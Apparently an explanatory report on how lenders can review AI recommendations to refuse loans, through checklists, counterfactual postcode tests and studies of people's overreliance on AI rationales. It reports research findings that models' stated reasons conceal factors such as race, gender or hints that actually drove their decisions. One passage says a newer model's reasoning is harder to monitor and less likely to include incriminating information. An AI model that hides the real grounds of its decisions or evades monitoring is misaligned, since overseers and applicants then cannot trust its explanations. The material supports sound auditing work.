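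In a debate, the person who made the argument answers the critical questions. AI systems can do this too, often well. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to nine models about their own reasoning on 200 moral dilemmas. Two judge models scored the answers, and people settled the judges' disagreements about failures. Of the scored defences, 18.2% failed on at least one criterion, and two of the nine models produced 67.8% of those failures. The usual fault was insufficient reasons, and irrelevant answers were very rare.

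The researchers chose dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer, so their result measures how well models defend a position, not how often the position is right. Coverage has a right answer, but a model that can defend its view of a moral dilemma can presumably also defend a coverage figure of 1.05. The reviewer therefore has to answer the critical questions from the records. The section "What do people do when an AI shows its reasoning?" covers how a model's replies affect the people who read them.

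### What makes an item work

A reviewer must be able to answer a checklist item from something other than the AI's own text. The item also needs a definite failing answer, the name of the record to open, and an instruction for what to do on failure. "Is the reasoning logical?" meets none of these requirements. A reviewer can answer yes after reading only the AI's text, and has no instruction to follow if the answer is no.

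| Weak item | Stronger item |
|---|---|
| Is the reasoning logical? | Recompute debt coverage from the accounts and the list of debts. Stop if it differs from the AI's figure by more than 0.05. |
| Has the AI considered all relevant factors? | List the required grounds in the register that the rationale omits. If there are any, check them before deciding. |
| Is the customer risk serious? | Write down the action that the credit policy attaches to this share of sales. If it is milder than the AI's, use the policy's. |
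| Is the recommendation free of bias? | Write down the date and result of the model's last postcode test. If there is no recent test, refer the file. |

An error within the tolerance can still change the decision. Suppose the AI reports coverage of 1.18 and the true figure is 1.21. The difference is only 0.03, so the first of the stronger items would pass, and the lender would refuse a firm that meets the floor of 1.20. The item should also fail whenever the two figures fall on opposite sides of the floor.

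Degani and Wiener recommend that the response to an item give a value, such as "altimeters, 30.10", instead of "checked" or "set". A pilot they quote from an incident report says that giving the value takes no longer. But people can give the right value without looking. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed shortly after taking off from Dallas–Fort Worth without its flaps extended. In the cockpit recording, the second officer calls "flaps", and less than a second later the first officer replies "fifteen, fifteen, green light". That reply would have been correct if the flaps had been extended. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrong setting and seen it as correct.

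An item is probably safer when the reviewer can't predict the answer. A pilot knows what the flap reading should be, but a reviewer can't predict the payments that will remain after a new loan because they differ from firm to firm. The reviewer could still copy the AI's coverage figure from the screen, so the item should require a number that the AI has not supplied, such as the total of those remaining payments.

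The record has to be independent too. If the same AI system extracted the list of debts from the firm's bank statements, recomputing coverage from that list will repeat any mistake in it.

### Twelve questions for executives

The closest business precedent for such a checklist is one that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in the *Harvard Business Review*. Kahneman was a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgment. The checklist is for executives who must accept a recommendation from their staff, reject it, or pass it to a higher level. Each question targets a bias and comes with a remedy.

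| Who answers | Question, shortened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1. Could self-interest have led the team into error? | Review with extra care, especially for optimism. |
| Reviewer | 2. Has the team fallen in love with its proposal? | Apply every other question rigorously. |
| Reviewer | 3. Did anyone on the team dissent, and did the team explore the dissent? | Seek out dissenting views, discreetly if necessary. |
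| Team | 4. Does the diagnosis lean on one memorable success? | Ask for more analogies and compare them closely. |
| Team | 5. Did the team consider credible alternatives? | Request more options. |
| Team | 6. If you had to decide again in a year, what information would you want, and can you get it now? | List the data that each kind of decision needs. |
| Team | 7. Where did the numbers come from? | Get figures from another model or a benchmark. |
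| Team | 8. Does the team assume that success in one area will carry over to another? | Look for more comparable examples. |
| Team | 9. Is the team attached to past decisions? | Consider the issue as a new chief executive would. |
| Proposal | 10. Is the central forecast too optimistic? | Compare with similar projects; simulate competitors' responses. |
| Proposal | 11. Is the worst case bad enough? | Hold a premortem. |
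| Proposal | 12. Is the team too cautious? | Share the risk with the team or remove it. |

Question 7 is an earlier version of the coverage item. Questions 5 and 12 would help in the case of the large customer, since a reviewer who asked for alternatives would soon find the loan condition. Some of the other questions need adapting. An AI system doesn't earn a bonus from the deal, so question 1 should concern the people who chose the system and wrote its instructions. Question 3 is hard to apply to an AI system because even if five runs of the same model produce five answers, those are not the views of five colleagues with different experience.

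Kahneman and colleagues want the reviewer to be completely independent of the recommending team. An executive who has signalled the preferred answer has in effect joined the team and can no longer judge its work. The same applies to an officer who tells an AI system to "write up the refusal for this one".

Most of the twelve questions have no definite failing answer. That suits an acquisition, where senior people can spend an afternoon debating the worst case, but a loan officer with only minutes per file needs narrower questions. The article recommends the list for decisions that are important and recurring, and advises against it for decisions an executive approves only as a formality.

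The evidence in the article is thin. It describes three executives, under invented names, who use the questions and avoid serious trouble. It also cites a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 investments, in which organisations that worked to reduce bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. That study covered efforts to reduce bias in general, and well-run companies may be more likely to make such efforts. Trials of other checklists are more informative ("Do checklists improve expert review where no AI is involved?").

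### Format, length and order

In a *read-and-do* checklist, each line tells the user what to do next, as in a recipe. In a *do-and-confirm* checklist, users do the work from memory, then go down the list to verify it. Most airlines use do-and-confirm, which Degani and Wiener call challenge-response, for normal flight. It gives the crew two chances to get each setting right, whereas a crew using read-and-do may lose its place after an interruption and never notice the skipped line.

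The choice is less clear for loan refusals. Do-and-confirm assumes that the officer has done the work, but an officer who has just read a fluent rationale may have done little except agree with it, so read-and-do is probably the better default for the figures. A lender that also wants the second look can have officers work out coverage before they see the AI's reasons.

Length is a problem in every field that uses checklists. Some older airliners had up to 76 items to check before starting the engines, and pilots complained of accidentally skipping lines. Degani and Wiener watched crews shorten the procedure by calling and answering several items at once. The experts interviewed for *Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations* all considered it crucial to limit length. One warned that lists grow because someone, often inexperienced, calls for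 a more comprehensive one.

A short list leaves some errors unchecked, so the designer has to rank them. Pilots call a checklist item a "killer item" if omitting it can cause an accident on its own. In the loan case, the killer items are coverage and trading time, since either alone can require refusal. Ordinary software can take over simpler checks, such as matching registration numbers. Boeing did this with the 757, leaving items that the aircraft's computer monitored off the normal checklist. Some airlines made their crews check those items anyway. Critics of relying on the computer could cite Delta 1141 and Northwest Flight 255, which both crashed after taking off without flaps and whose automatic warnings had failed.

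The most critical items belong near the top, because the chance of an interruption grows as the review goes on. An item must also come at a time when somebody can answer it. One crew at Denver reached the fuel item on the preflight checklist before anyone had fuelled the plane. They deferred the item, took off, and discovered the omission about ten minutes into the flight. Reviewers will likewise defer and then overlook a loan item that needs audited accounts if the accounts arrive a week after the review.

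Tick boxes are quick to complete and easy to count, but a reviewer can tick them without opening the file. Free text takes longer, and two officers' sentences are hard to compare. A space for a number or a date works better than either for recording facts. A line of free text is more useful at the end, where the officer has to explain what the remaining grounds justify.

A *stop rule* specifies which failures end the review. Most failures should remove one ground and let the review continue, because a refusal with a bad ground may also have a good one. If every failure ends the review, a trivial mismatch will hold up a sound decision, and officers may start passing items to keep files moving. Some failures should end the review, because otherwise an officer can record a forbidden ground and approve the refusal anyway.

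### Pilot and cut

Officers should try the draft checklist on old files while somebody watches, because a completed form would not show whether they had read the items or recited them from memory. Degani and Wiener saw pilots at night take the checklist card from its slot and run through the items from memory, without turning on a light to read it.

An item needs rewriting if two officers give different answers for the same file. It should be removed if officers can complete it by copying from the rationale. If every file passes an item, the designer should consider cutting it, unless it guards against something rare and very costly. Items borrowed from another checklist need the same trial. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which covers safety checklists, advises hospitals to evaluate and modify any checklist they take from another practice. A small pilot can find unclear and slow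 items, but measuring whether the list improves decisions requires a larger test ("How can an organisation find out whether its checklist works?").

### A checklist for the equipment loan

This list is for an officer reviewing a recommendation to refuse.

| Do this | Open | Fails if | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the firm's registration number and accounting year with those the AI used. | Application; accounts | Either differs. | Stop. Return the file. |
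| 2. Add up the payments that will continue after the new loan. Write the total, then divide income by it. | Accounts; list of debts | Coverage differs from the AI's by more than 0.05, or falls on the other side of 1.20. | Use your figure. If it is 1.20 or more, strike the ground. |
| 3. Write the firm's months of trading beside the policy's minimum. | Company register; credit policy | The AI counts trading time against a firm that meets the minimum. | Strike the ground. |
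| 4. Write the largest customer's share of sales and the action the policy attaches to it. | Sales ledger; credit policy | The policy's action is milder than the AI's. | Use the policy's action for this ground. |
| 5. Look up every other ground the AI gives. | Register of grounds | A ground is forbidden or missing from the register. | Forbidden: stop and call compliance. Missing: ask the policy's owner. |
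| 6. Check the file for grounds in the register that the AI did not mention. | Register; whole file | One applies. | Add it to the decision and the letter. |
| 7. List the surviving grounds and write the action they require. | Credit policy | It is not the action the AI recommended. | Reject the recommendation. Take the action you wrote. |
| 8. Find the latest test of whether postcodes change this model's recommendations. | Model test log | There is no test from the past three months, or the test found an effect. | Pass the file to an officer who has not seen the recommendation. |

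The registration number check comes before the coverage check, although it matters less often, because every later figure depends on having the right accounts. Item 6 guards against refusals like the one in Arunkumar's housing example, where the explanation named only one of the two bars to admission.

On the invented refusal, item 1 passes. For item 2, the officer leaves out the debt that the new loan will repay, writes 50,000 and gets coverage of 1.26. This is above the floor, while the AI's figure was 0.21 lower and below it, so the officer strikes the ground. At item 3, the officer writes 26 beside 24 and strikes the trading-time ground too. At item 4, the officer finds that a share of 45% calls for a condition rather than refusal. Items 5 and 6 pass because the AI gave no other grounds and the file contains none. At item 7, only the condition is left, so the officer rejects the refusal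 and, if item 8 passes, approves the loan with the condition.

The first seven items don't detect the postcode's influence, and no reading of this one file could, because every document would look the same if the postcode had played no part. For item 8, the officer checks the log for evidence from other cases. If the lender has tested the model, the log shows the effect and the item fails. If nobody has tested it, the item also fails, but the officer learns only that the effect is unknown. Running the test is a separate job, covered in "How can reviewers test whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation?" Since the answer is the same for every file that week, a busy lender could check the log each Monday and take the item off the sheet.

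In the earlier variant with an income of 58,000, item 2 also fails. Item 7 passes because the corrected coverage of 1.16 is still below the floor. If item 8 passes too, the lender refuses the loan and puts the correct number in the letter.

### How a generic checklist compares

GSDC's *Hallucination & Verification Checklist* (2025) comes from a training organisation's workshop on writing instructions for AI. It has seven points to check in any AI output that people will share externally or use in a decision. By its own estimates, all seven take 15 to 25 minutes.

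The loan refusal would probably pass all of GSDC's checks on sources, dates, names and internal consistency, because the AI's figures are in the file and its arithmetic is correct. For bias, GSDC suggests asking the AI to argue the opposite position and treating an equally convincing reply as a sign that the original was mere framing. A capable model could argue either side of most borderline loans, so this test would not distinguish a sound refusal from an unsound one or reveal the postcode's role.

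The other two points are more likely to be caught. A specialist's spot-check could find the coverage error if the reviewer happened to pick that claim and the specialist opened the list of debts. If the lender had put its credit policy in the AI's instructions, checking whether the AI followed them could also catch the misuse of the trading time and the customer's share.

*AI Output* (Hom, 2026), a blog post for internal auditors, recommends opening the cited sources, asking the AI about its assumptions and doubts, and verifying any number that goes into a decision. The officer's check of the number would confirm 1.05 unless it started from the individual debts. Asking about assumptions might reveal the assumption that every debt would continue, a useful lead that the officer would still have to check against the file.

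Generic lists are better at catching invented sources and misattributed quotations, which the loan checklist doesn't cover. An organisation could reasonably use a generic list for its memos and press releases, and write its own checklists only for decisions that it makes often and that are expensive to get wrong.

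## How can reviewers test whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation?

For item 8 of the loan checklist, the officer consults a log of postcode tests. Somebody has to run those tests, because reading the stated reasoning cannot replace them. A reason drove a recommendation only if the AI would have been less likely to make that recommendation without it, and the file contains only the recommendation the AI made.

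In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, a 55-year-old janitor applies for a loan and reports an income of $156,564. When the application describes him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 writes that this income is exceptionally high for a janitor, raises the possibility of fraud and rejects him. When the application describes him as African American, the model describes the same income as strong and approves the loan. An experienced loan officer might doubt that income too, so anyone who read only the rejection would probably think it was careful work.

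Asking the model to explain its decision produces more text with the same problem. Tools for inspecting a model's internals haven't solved it either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising answers from language models and edited the prompts to find the causes. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

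The researchers then asked a second model to read a transcript and predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Access to three tools that read the first model's internal activity did not improve the predictions. The researchers point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

### Two kinds of counterfactual test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the two main kinds of counterfactual test for language software. Its method, CheckList, is for people testing a model rather than people reviewing a file. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something that should not matter and expects the output to stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known way. Both kinds of test come from software engineering.

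Ribeiro and colleagues tried the tests on commercial programs that classify text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the classification, but Google's program failed 20.8% of these tests. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should never make the program rate a tweet as more positive, but it failed 34.6% of those tests. In a separate trial, practitioners using CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

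Those programs are long out of date, but the method suits lending well because a lender can know that the postcode shouldn't change a decision even without knowing the right decision.

CheckList examines what a model does. Testing faithfulness also requires comparing the result with what the model wrote. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults. An explanation is *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites a factor that did not. An invariance test can reveal an incomplete explanation if, for example, changing the postcode changes the recommendation but the rationale never mentions the postcode. A directional test can reveal an unsound explanation if changing the stated reason has no effect on the recommendation.

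Directional tests are easy to misread when a refusal has several grounds. Suppose a tester raises the firm's income from 63,000 to 75,000, so that even the AI's faulty method gives coverage of 1.25. The AI may still recommend refusal because of the trading time and the large customer, even if coverage contributed to its original recommendation.

Arunkumar measured a related problem in explanations of refusals by rule systems. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% included nothing the applicant could change to reverse the decision. But the five most advanced models cited enough to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons.

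The tester should therefore begin by changing all the stated grounds together. In the loan case, that means coverage of 1.50, five years of trading and no customer above 15% of sales. If the AI still recommends refusal, an unstated factor is probably responsible. If it now recommends approval, the tester can restore the grounds one at a time to see which brings back the refusal.

An edit can also change a model's answer regardless of what the edit says. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to answer trivia questions by choosing among options, each with a short profile, and to name what a rejected option lacked. One model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar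 length to the same profile.

With three models and four options, adding the fact the model said was missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The result did not hold with three other models, or when the original three had six options. The most reliable finding was that a sentence irrelevant to the stated reason attracted more choices when Rastogi put it in the profile the model had criticised than in one the model hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

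These models are much weaker than those a bank would probably use, and trivia differs from lending, but the control is still worth copying. A lender that tests the effect of better coverage should also test an equally visible change that has no bearing on credit, such as adding the name of the firm's auditor.

### Finding factors that nobody suspected

The invented lender already suspects that the postcode affects the recommendation. A model may also respond to features that nobody has thought to test, so Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for them. For each combination of model and task, their procedure works as follows.

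1. *Propose factors.* Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads those 30 applications and lists features that might sway a biased decision-maker. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. *Write the pairs.* For each factor, another model writes two versions of every application it receives, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes or reverses it. A third model looks for other differences between the versions. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed factors.
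3. *Set aside openly stated factors.* If the tested model cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, the software drops that factor.
4. *Compare the decisions.* The tested model decides on both versions. *McNemar's test* then uses only the pairs with different decisions, and measures whether more of them go one way than chance would explain.
5. *Correct for the number of tests.* At the usual 5% threshold, a search through 100 harmless factors would flag about five. The researchers apply the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 5% by the number of factors. With 30 to 190 factors per model, the threshold falls to between about 0.0016 and 0.0003.
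6. *Read the explanations of the flips.* A factor counts as hidden only if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

The search tests factors in stages, using more applications each time. It stops testing a factor early when the answer is clear or a clear answer has become very unlikely. This reduces the cost by about a third.

The researchers ran the procedure on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table lists the hidden factors they found. Each effect is the percentage-point difference in acceptance rates between the two versions.

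| Task and number of cases | Version the models favoured | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, 1,336 | Female candidate | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| | Black candidate, or a name suggesting one | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| | Spanish speaker | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans, 2,500 | Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| | Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| | Formal writing | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
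| | Ethnic minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| | Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Admissions, 1,500 | Female applicant | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| | Racial minority, or a name suggesting one | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The two loan applications that differed by one sentence about religion were one of the 2,500 pairs used to measure the 3.7-point effect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-religion version more often, and a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in a million tests. The model's explanations cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where the decision differed between the two versions.

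Every hidden gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. A tester who looked only for harm to minorities would have missed all of these effects. Writing style is a less obvious risk for a lender, because it may vary depending on whether the customer or the customer's accountant prepared the forms.

The researchers tested the procedure on known biases by giving one model secret instructions to favour certain applicants and hide it. The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret biases. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases in a matching set that the researchers had told the model to disclose.

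The evidence for individual effects is weaker than it may appear from the table. Of the 52 effects, 17 have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, even though they passed the McNemar test. Much of the discrepancy probably arises because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method normally used for two separate groups, which loses the precision gained from pairing.

Reviewers also need to interpret the 30% limit carefully, because it is based on how often a model mentions a factor, not on whether the factor influenced its recommendation. The procedure found no hidden biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, but it had already excluded most demographic factors because the model discussed them so often. The limit can also exclude a factor that the model dismissed, because the researchers count statements like "not a factor" as mentions. A lender has to address the use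 of a prohibited factor whether or not the model's explanation mentions it.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Paired versions may differ in ways that their check misses. The search can't find a factor that o3 never proposes, and the strict threshold hides small effects. All the hiring decisions concerned software engineering. Results also varied between runs. In five runs of the loan task on one model, a gender effect appeared every time, but an ethnicity effect appeared only twice.

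The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the model a lender uses today, which is a reason to repeat the test on that model.

### The postcode test, worked through

For a single suspected factor, a lender can skip the search. The tester takes 1,000 past applications and makes two copies of each, one with a postcode from district A and one with a postcode from district B. The street address has to change too, along with anything else that would give the district away. The AI then assesses all 2,000 copies with exactly the instructions it uses for real applicants. The invented results are:

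| | Refuse with postcode B | Approve with postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse with postcode A** | 310 | 46 |
| **Approve with postcode A** | 18 | 626 |

In 936 pairs the postcode made no difference. In the other 64 the recommendation flipped, 46 times against district A and 18 times against district B. If the postcode had no systematic effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the tester would expect about 32 of each. McNemar's statistic measures the distance from an even split:

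$$\frac{(46-18)^2}{46+18}=\frac{784}{64}=12.25$$

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a statistic this large would occur about 5 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0005). The AI recommends refusal for 35.6% of the applications with postcode A and 32.8% of the same applications with postcode B. The *net effect* is (46 − 18)/1,000, or 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 4.4).

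The postcode may not have decided all 64 cases, because a language model's answers usually vary somewhat at random, and a borderline file can flip even when nothing has changed. Random flips should go in each direction about equally often, so the test measures the imbalance between the two directions. The tester can measure the randomness directly by running some of the files twice with the same postcode.

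The number of files also matters. With only 200 pairs, the same tendency would produce roughly 9 flips one way and 4 the other. The statistic would be 25/13, or about 1.9. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a value at least that large would still occur about one time in six. A log entry of "200 files tested, no effect found" would therefore be little reassurance.

The tester also has to report how many factors the lender tried. With the Bonferroni correction, p ≈ 0.0005 would barely pass if the postcode were one of 100 factors tried, but would fail if it were one of 150.

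Next the tester reads the explanations for the 64 flipped pairs. In 8 of them (12.5%), at least one of the two explanations cites the postcode as a reason. This is well below the 30% limit, so the postcode counts as a hidden factor. The explanations for the other 56 pairs give reasons such as coverage, trading time and dependence on a customer, many of which may be true.

This result shows a tendency in the model but doesn't identify which applicants it harmed. To test one disputed refusal, the officer can run each version 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their prompts. If the AI refuses the firm 25 times with its real postcode and 8 times with the other, the postcode clearly affects the decision on that file. If the counts are 28 and 27, there is no sign of an effect, though 30 runs are too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

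The obvious remedy is to remove the postcode before the AI sees the file. Luo and colleagues automate a broader version of this. A second model finds and deletes everything in the input that the first explanation didn't credit, then gives the original model the shortened question. They tested this on factual questions with an added hint, such as a remark that the user liked one of the answers. For one small model, the correlation between how much each part of the question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87, and for another it rose from 0.34 to 0.92.

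A lender should be wary of deleting every fact that the explanation leaves out. In the loan case, the AI never mentioned that the new loan would pay off an old one. The automated remedy could delete that fact, making the explanation more faithful to how the AI decided while leaving the wrong refusal in place. Removing only the postcode avoids this problem, but other details may still reveal the district, so the lender has to repeat the test afterwards.

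### How faithful are the explanations of other models?

Hiring is the closest parallel to the postcode. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked well with simple prompts but stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates.

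The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic details changed. The model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases. Arcuschin and colleagues later used the same set of résumés, so the two studies' hiring results are not fully independent, but both found that the explanations conceal the effect.

Karvonen and Marks also found that a model could infer race from membership of a college's alumni network, so removing one field may not be enough. Their remedy, which alters the model's internal activity, reduced the differences to below 2.5 points, but a lender that rents a model over the internet usually cannot do this. Because a paragraph of company background brought the bias back, a lender should rerun its postcode test whenever it edits the AI's instructions or the vendor replaces the model.

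Experiments with planted hints give similar results on simpler questions. According to Luo and colleagues, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models often followed hints without crediting them. Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement on two small models from 2026. When a hint changed the answer, the explanation mentioned the hint about 22% of the time for one model and 12% for the other, after adjusting for chance. When the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion, those figures fell to 2% and zero among answers that the hint still changed. An instruction to "disregard the postcode" could likewise leave some of the postcode's influence in place while removing evidence of it from the explanation.

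Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without them. Models trained in long reasoning were more faithful than others in that paper, but not perfectly so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than their conventional counterparts, but it used only one type of hint. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a related model that lacks this training and found the same number of hidden biases in each model's loan decisions. Reasoning training may improve faithfulness on some tasks, but a lender has no good reason to assume that it does so for loan decisions.

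Newer models can be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's technical documentation calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

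Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and the company says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The evidence doesn't measure whether Astra would mention a postcode, but it is a reason not to wait for the next model to make explanations trustworthy. OpenAI also calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

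### Does the cause matter if the reasons are good?

A manager might object to this testing by arguing, much as Muralidharan and Savulescu do, that a decision's causes matter little once the stated grounds support it. Businesses also don't usually run experiments on their managers.

The objection holds for a one-off decision that people reason through themselves. Suppose an AI system recommends building a warehouse, and the investment committee decides to build it after working through the forecasts and comparing the alternatives. The system may have favoured the proposal because it was well written, but that matters little now, because the committee has its own reasons and would have rejected the project if the figures had been poor. A counterfactual test would also be of little use, since the company will not make 1,000 decisions like this one.

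The committee has to start from the evidence rather than from the AI's argument. In the janitor's case, the hidden factor led the model to describe his income as a strength in one explanation and a warning sign in the other. A committee that checks only the points an AI raised may confirm all of them and still let the bias in their selection affect its decision.

The objection fails when the same model makes recommendations on thousands of files. If 10,000 firms a year applied from district A, an effect of 2.8 points would mean about 280 more refusals than if the AI treated them like firms in district B. Each refusal letter might give a true and sensible reason, so checking letters one at a time would not reveal the difference. The lender also loses money if those firms would have repaid their loans.

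Even a strict rule doesn't fully remove the problem. Suppose the lender's policy requires 24 months of trading but allows exceptions for promising firms, and the AI recommends exceptions more often in district B. The AI can cite a real breach of the rule for every refusal in district A, while similar firms in district B receive loans.

The objection is weakest when discrimination is at issue. Under US case law on pretext, an employer can have a good reason for rejecting a candidate and still break the law if race was the real reason. US credit law also requires lenders to state the reasons they actually relied on. In such cases, whether a decision is right depends partly on the reasons that drove it, and better arguments for the same outcome cannot show what those reasons were.

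Testing every factor on every model would be expensive, and many of the effects would be harmless. A lender can start with the forbidden grounds in its register and factors that might act as proxies for them, then search more broadly if the AI handles enough files to justify the cost. Decisions that follow mechanically from a few figures need less of this testing, because ordinary software can apply the rule without using the postcode.

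## What do people do when an AI shows its reasoning?

A lender that has tested its AI system for hidden factors still relies on an officer to read each recommendation and catch any mistakes. Showing the officer the AI's reasons may not help. In several recent experiments, reading the reasons mostly made people agree with the AI more often, and their decisions did not reliably improve.

Whether more agreement is good depends on which recommendations people accept. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong. A *productive override* is a reviewer's rejection of a recommendation that was in fact wrong. Suppose an AI system makes 100 loan recommendations, of which 80 are right. One officer sees only the recommendations, and another also reads the reasons. The results are invented:

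| | Recommendations only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Productive overrides | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 76 | 75 |

The second officer agrees with the AI 89 times instead of 80 and makes one more mistake. If that officer had accepted only 13 of the wrong recommendations, they would have made 79 correct decisions, more than the first officer, simply by being easier to persuade. A study that reports only how often people followed the AI therefore can't show whether the reasons helped.

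### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals and made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal was good enough for the next round. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

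*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier draft from 2024, describes the design in more detail. The proposals came from a health equity competition, and GPT-4 made the recommendations. The researchers counted 72 evaluators as experts because those evaluators were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve. The other 156 were community screeners. Each evaluator worked under two of the three conditions. The scoring guide included both objective criteria, which a reader can settle from facts, and subjective ones, which call for an opinion.

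The paper's conclusions have become less favourable to rationales with each version. The 2024 draft mainly reported how often people followed the AI. Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were no more resistant than others. The draft warned that people might be accepting the AI's conclusions uncritically. But the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the draft, *The Future of Decision-Making*, called the AI that gave rationales "particularly effective", partly because people followed it more.

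In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but adding rationales did not improve decisions over bare recommendations. Evaluators tended to agree when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria, though neither quality shows that the rationale is true.

The 2026 version, quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a more negative result. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The harm fell mainly on good proposals. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, and they rejected substantially more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. They also made fewer productive overrides. The researchers' explanation is that evaluators relied on persuasive text instead of checking independently.

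*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post from the technology-services firm Okoone, reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale. The decisions of people who saw no recommendation matched the AI's 54% of the time. Evaluators who saw rationales let fewer weak proposals through but rejected more strong ones, a difference in errors that the overall agreement rate would not have revealed.

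Okoone reports that the researchers connect this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejection also feels easier to defend because it commits nobody to spending money. Mistaken rejections seldom come to light, which suits a nervous reviewer. A lender eventually learns which of its loans were bad, but rarely learns how a refused firm would have done.

The experiment has limits. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may give better recommendations, more persuasive rationales or both. Four experts' judgments served as the benchmark, and nobody yet knows how the projects would have turned out. Reviewers also have little information to check recommendations against during early screening. The researchers suggest that rationales might work differently at a later stage, or in fraud detection, where an organisation may want its staff to be more cautious.

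### When the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't

Reviewers often know things that aren't in the file. A recruiter has met the candidate, for example, and a loan officer may have visited the borrower's workshop. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

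The study's 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula not shown to the AI determined who was a good hire. It gave these ratings weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so personality fit mattered most.

Two invented candidates show how much the AI could miss. One scores 5 for education, 5 for experience and 1 for fit, and the other scores 3, 3 and 5. The first leads 11.0 to 6.6 on education and experience alone, but the second leads 14.1 to 12.5 once fit is included.

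The experiment went as follows.

1. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, from which they could infer roughly what made a good hire. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the same ten cases without the personality ratings.
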